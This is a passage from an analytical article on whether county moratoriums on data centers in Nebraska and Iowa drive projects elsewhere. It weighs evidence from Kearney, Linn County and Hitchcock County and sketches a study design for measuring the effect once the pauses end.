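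Kearney was trying to attract data centers long before any county paused them, so there is no reason to think that the large center planned there moved from a county with a moratorium. Gentry reported that its developer, Worldwide Mission Critical, would replace a 100 MW cryptocurrency mine.

Linn County offers better evidence that local rules can change a project's jurisdiction, though not its location. Google sought annexation into Palo before the county's moratorium, so it was reacting to the permanent rules or to the prospect of more rules. In Hitchcock County, Nebraska, a developer got a permit about seven months after the 2025 pause ended. One small project doesn't prove much, but it shows that a pause doesn't necessarily end a developer's interest.

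Better evidence would come from a study of counties where developers had already signed land options or asked a utility for power. The study would compare counties that adopted a pause with similar ones that didn't, and track whether each project went ahead, moved or was canceled over several years after the pauses ended. It would also have to separate the effect of the pause from that of the rules that followed, since a strict noise limit could drive away a developer who had been willing to wait.

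Simply comparing counties with and without moratoriums would be misleading. Otoe County adopted its moratorium because developers were interested in building there, and a county with no spare power might never need one. Counties with moratoriums could therefore end up with more data centers than those without, even if every moratorium discouraged some investment.

Nebraska's utilities may soon have some of the necessary data. LB1010 requires disclosures about a customer's requests elsewhere, which could show whether a project left the state or moved to the next county. Most of the 2026 pauses were less than six months old in early December, so few had ended and could be studied in full. The first useful comparison could come in late 2027, after the pauses in Otoe, Plymouth and Woodbury counties are due to end and developers have had time to apply.
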